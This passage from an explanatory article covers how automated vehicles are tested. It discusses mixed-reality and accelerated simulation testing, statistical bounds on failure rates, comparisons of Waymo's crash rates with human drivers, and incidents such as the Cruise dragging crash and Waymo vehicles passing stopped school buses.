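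A human driver also faced the hidden jaywalkers, watching the altered video on a screen in the car. The team varied where the jaywalkers appeared to keep the driver from braking early. The driver had one collision, when several people moved quickly into the road. The reported rate of 8% is consistent with one collision in 12 runs, and with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 38%. The driver avoided a collision in most runs while taking only 32 seconds on average, so an alert person could pass most of these tests without driving very slowly.

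The imitation-learned policy collided more often with jaywalkers than with cars running red lights, although its training had included jaywalkers but no cars running red lights. Shen and colleagues suspect that it braked late because the delay on the real car differed from the delay in training. They had seldom seen this fault when they checked the policy on recordings, which is a good argument for testing on a real car. But neither program had trained in simulated traffic, so the results do not measure the behaviour gap.

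To check how realistic the method was, the team had the hand-written planner approach a real obstacle and then a virtual copy of it. The car stopped without a collision in both cases, but its stopping points differed by an average of 1.1 m. The virtual jaywalkers are harder to validate because each follows a scripted path, so even with a real car, mixed-reality testing still depends on the developer's choices about how other road users behave.

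*Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists using a coupled In-the-Loop Test* (2025) describes a test in which a person on a stationary bicycle and a real automated shuttle meet in a shared virtual scene and react to each other in real time. The cyclist can therefore do things that no programmer thought of. To validate the set-up, the researchers compared the shuttle's path in the virtual scene with its path on a proving ground in three manoeuvres, including a double lane change. This confirms that the shuttle moves realistically, but not that a cyclist who cannot get hurt takes the same risks as one in traffic.

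### A 2026 test at Mcity

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. Most of the tests took place in a simulated copy of the site. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills, where a single collision meant failure.

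The system had no collisions in the 50 cases where a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was on a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the 33 cases where one crossed elsewhere. It handled every car that cut in, but collided in 71% of the cases where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

The contrast between the two kinds of crossing is similar to the assumption about crosswalks in the Tempe crash. However, the cases may also have differed in difficulty, because the team deliberately included many high-risk ones. A cleaner comparison would have the same person cross at the same speed and distance, with and without a painted crosswalk.

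The team also tested real cars on the Mcity track. A Tesla using version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed both skills tests it attempted, one involving another vehicle and the other a vulnerable road user. Liu and colleagues say these runs demonstrate that the method works on real cars but are not a full assessment of the Tesla.

### How much driving would be enough

No collisions in 50 cases does not mean that the collision rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

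(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 50 cases, the upper bound is 6%. It applies only to the same mix of cases, driven by the same software.

The rule shows why rare violations are hard to study on the road. In the earlier example, drivers ran a red light in 0.14% of junction encounters, and 14 encounters in a million were dangerous. Showing that the ego vehicle fails in fewer than 1% of dangerous encounters would require 300 of them in a row without a failure.

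| What the road test should show | Dangerous encounters needed | Junction encounters | Driving time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in under 10%, with no collisions | 30 | 2.1 million | 4 years |
| Fails in under 1%, with no collisions | 300 | 21 million | 41 years |
| Fails in under 1%, with one collision | 474 | 34 million | 64 years |

One car could not cover 21 million encounters in a practical amount of time, but 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day could do it in about five weeks. For a large fleet, total distance is therefore not the main difficulty with this violation. A software update can change the policy before the test is complete, and someone has to count the dangerous encounters that ended safely, which public crash reports leave out.

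Deaths are much rarer. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles with no human driver. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the 0.022 the paper calculates for human drivers in the same areas. To show a rate below the human one, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

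### Making dangerous behaviour more common

Accelerated testing reduces the driving needed by making dangerous behaviour much more frequent in the simulator than in reality. The simulator then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. A 2023 *Nature* paper by Feng and colleagues describes a version that uses reinforcement learning. *Part II* combines this kind of testing with the skills tests, following the plan in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026).

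The estimated crash rate over n simulated runs is

rate = (1/n) Σ cᵢ × p(i)/q(i)

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. p(i) is the real-world probability of the behaviour in that run, and q(i) is its probability in the test.

For example, the test might make half of all crossing cars run the red light, instead of 0.14%. Each crash with one of these cars then counts as 0.0014/0.5 = 0.0028 of a crash. If 10,000 runs produce 100 such crashes, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0028/10,000, or 28 per million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 3.6 million runs to produce 100 crashes, so the accelerated test is about 360 times as fast.

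The simulator can also control when the other car runs the light. If only 1 in 50 violations would normally be timed to cause a crash, and the test raises that share to half, the speed-up grows by another factor of 25, to about 9,000. Real systems find these dangerous situations by training the other vehicles to challenge the ego vehicle, much as adversarial training does. Liu and colleagues report a speed-up of several orders of magnitude.

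The result depends on the accuracy of the estimate of p. If the crossing traffic were mostly motorcyclists, who ran 18.6% of lights in the Changsha study, an estimate based on the motorists' 0.14% would be about 130 times too low. The 2% crash rate per violation would still be correct, but the test would not show how often the ego vehicle would meet a violation. If the traffic model gives a behaviour a p of zero, that behaviour adds nothing to the result, even if people do it every day.

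Liu and colleagues checked their simulated human traffic against five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was close to that in Ann Arbor. This is a stronger check than the realism scores for learned traffic, because it covers rare events. But a crash rate depends on both how often people make mistakes and how often others avoid the resulting collision, so a model that underestimates both could still match the recorded rate. An automated vehicle that is worse than people at avoiding these collisions would then look safer than it is, because the simulation would expose it to too few mistakes.

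In this traffic, Autoware.Universe crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. That rate would still be poor even if the frequencies were far off, but for a system close to human performance, an error of a factor of two could change whether it appears safer than a human driver.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo is the only company in the United States that publishes enough mileage for its driverless fleet for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo releases its mileage voluntarily, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The preprint by Teoh and Kidd, who work at IIHS and have submitted it to a journal, covers 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own figures run to June 2026.

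Automated-vehicle companies have had to report minor crashes that human drivers would not report to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes while operating without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Both rates exclude motorways.

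Waymo instead counts the crashes with a reported injury over 271.3 million miles driven by its vehicles, and estimates how many an average human driver would have had over the same distance. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles.

| Crash type | IIHS: Waymo crashes | IIHS: Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) | Waymo: injury crashes, expected → actual |
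|---|---|---|---|
| Junction (side or angle impact for IIHS) | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) | 404 → 15 |
| Rear-end, all | 19 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) | 169 → 88 |
| Waymo vehicle hits the one ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) | – |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) | – |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 93 → 7 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 65 → 9 |

The IIHS figures for pedestrians and cyclists come from so few crashes that the true rate could be higher than the rate for human drivers. Waymo's figures, which draw on more data, suggest a clear improvement for both groups, but they depend on Waymo's estimate of the human rate.

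The two human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo expects an average driver to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Across all cities, the figures are 3.77 and 1.49. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the rate by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which may be busier. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they have a large effect on the result.

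Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would still be 55% below the lower human figure. That comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor alleged injuries. But 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people who could be injured.

### Other people's mistakes

Human drivers cause some of their crashes by driving drunk, getting distracted or running red lights. A driverless car could crash less often simply by avoiding such mistakes, even if it coped with other people's mistakes no better than a human driver does. Two-vehicle crashes give a rough estimate of this effect. If one driver causes each crash, an average driver causes half of the two-vehicle crashes they are in, so a car that made no mistakes but handled other people's no better than average would have half as many of these crashes.

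For side and angle impacts, the IIHS estimate is 0.39 times the human rate, which is below one half. But the interval extends to 0.59, so the result doesn't rule out a car that only avoids its own mistakes. Waymo's figures suggest more clearly that its cars do better than that. Half of the 404 expected junction crashes would be 202, and Waymo had 15. Scaling the benchmark down to the overall IIHS injury rate would reduce the 202 to about 80, still far more than 15.

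Waymo's cars therefore probably avoid many junction crashes that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause. They may do so by responding quickly, approaching junctions more slowly or choosing easier routes. The crash counts do not show which of these explanations are correct, or how many of the other drivers ran a red light.

Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study hit the vehicle ahead twice in two-vehicle crashes. At the human rate, they would have done so about 22 times. This is the most relevant comparison for hard braking, and it is good evidence that the cars keep enough distance and brake in time for the stops they meet in city traffic. It does not cover motorway speeds.

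The evidence is weaker for crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo vehicle from behind. The IIHS rate for these crashes is 40% lower than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's figures combine them with crashes in which the Waymo vehicle hits the car ahead, and the overall rate of rear-end injury crashes is 48% lower. We would expect a reduction of about that size if Waymo vehicles almost never hit the car ahead but were hit from behind as often as human-driven cars.

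Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, although they relied on accounts the companies had submitted. In 28 of the crashes, the vehicle was stationary before the crash. A better driving policy could have prevented few of those, except perhaps where the vehicle had stopped abruptly or in a bad place.

These records do not show whether training in simulation produced the good results. Developers of driverless fleets do not publish enough detail to establish what traffic their deployed policies encountered in training, or which decisions follow hand-written rules. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore consistent with either a small behaviour gap in its simulators or a large one offset by road data, cautious rules or remote assistance.

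### Incidents and their causes

Individual incidents can show causes that crash rates do not. In 2016, a Google self-driving car collided with a bus during a lane change. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the collision to a wrong assumption about how the surrounding traffic would behave, namely that the bus would yield and leave the car room. This is the clearest public-road example of the kind of error a policy could learn from simulated traffic that always yields. But a planner can also get this assumption from a hand-written rule or from recordings of real traffic, so the crash does not show that simulated traffic was to blame. It is legal, and not rare, for a bus to keep going, so this behaviour is abnormal only relative to a model in which buses always yield.

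Investigators traced the failure in the Tempe crash to misclassification and a hand-written assumption about crosswalks, while the Santa Monica investigations have not reached a conclusion. In the 2023 Cruise crash, as Teoh and colleagues summarise it, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her. Few traffic models would produce a pedestrian being thrown into a car's path, but the dragging was the automated car's own behaviour.

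Waymo vehicles' repeated failures to stop for school buses belong in a different category. A vehicle with no safety operator prompted the first federal investigation, in October 2025, by driving round a stopped bus. According to NHTSA, it passed the bus's extended stop arm and came near children who were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Reuters reports that in one of them a vehicle stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

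In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB. Waymo said it had already updated all of them by 17 November. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified had happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

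These incidents are not evidence of the behaviour gap, because the buses had stopped lawfully with their lights flashing. The defect concerned whether the Waymo vehicle stayed stopped, as the law requires. In some cases it had already slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on, so a failure to anticipate the bus's behaviour does not explain those cases. The incidents would also not appear in the crash comparisons, because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash.
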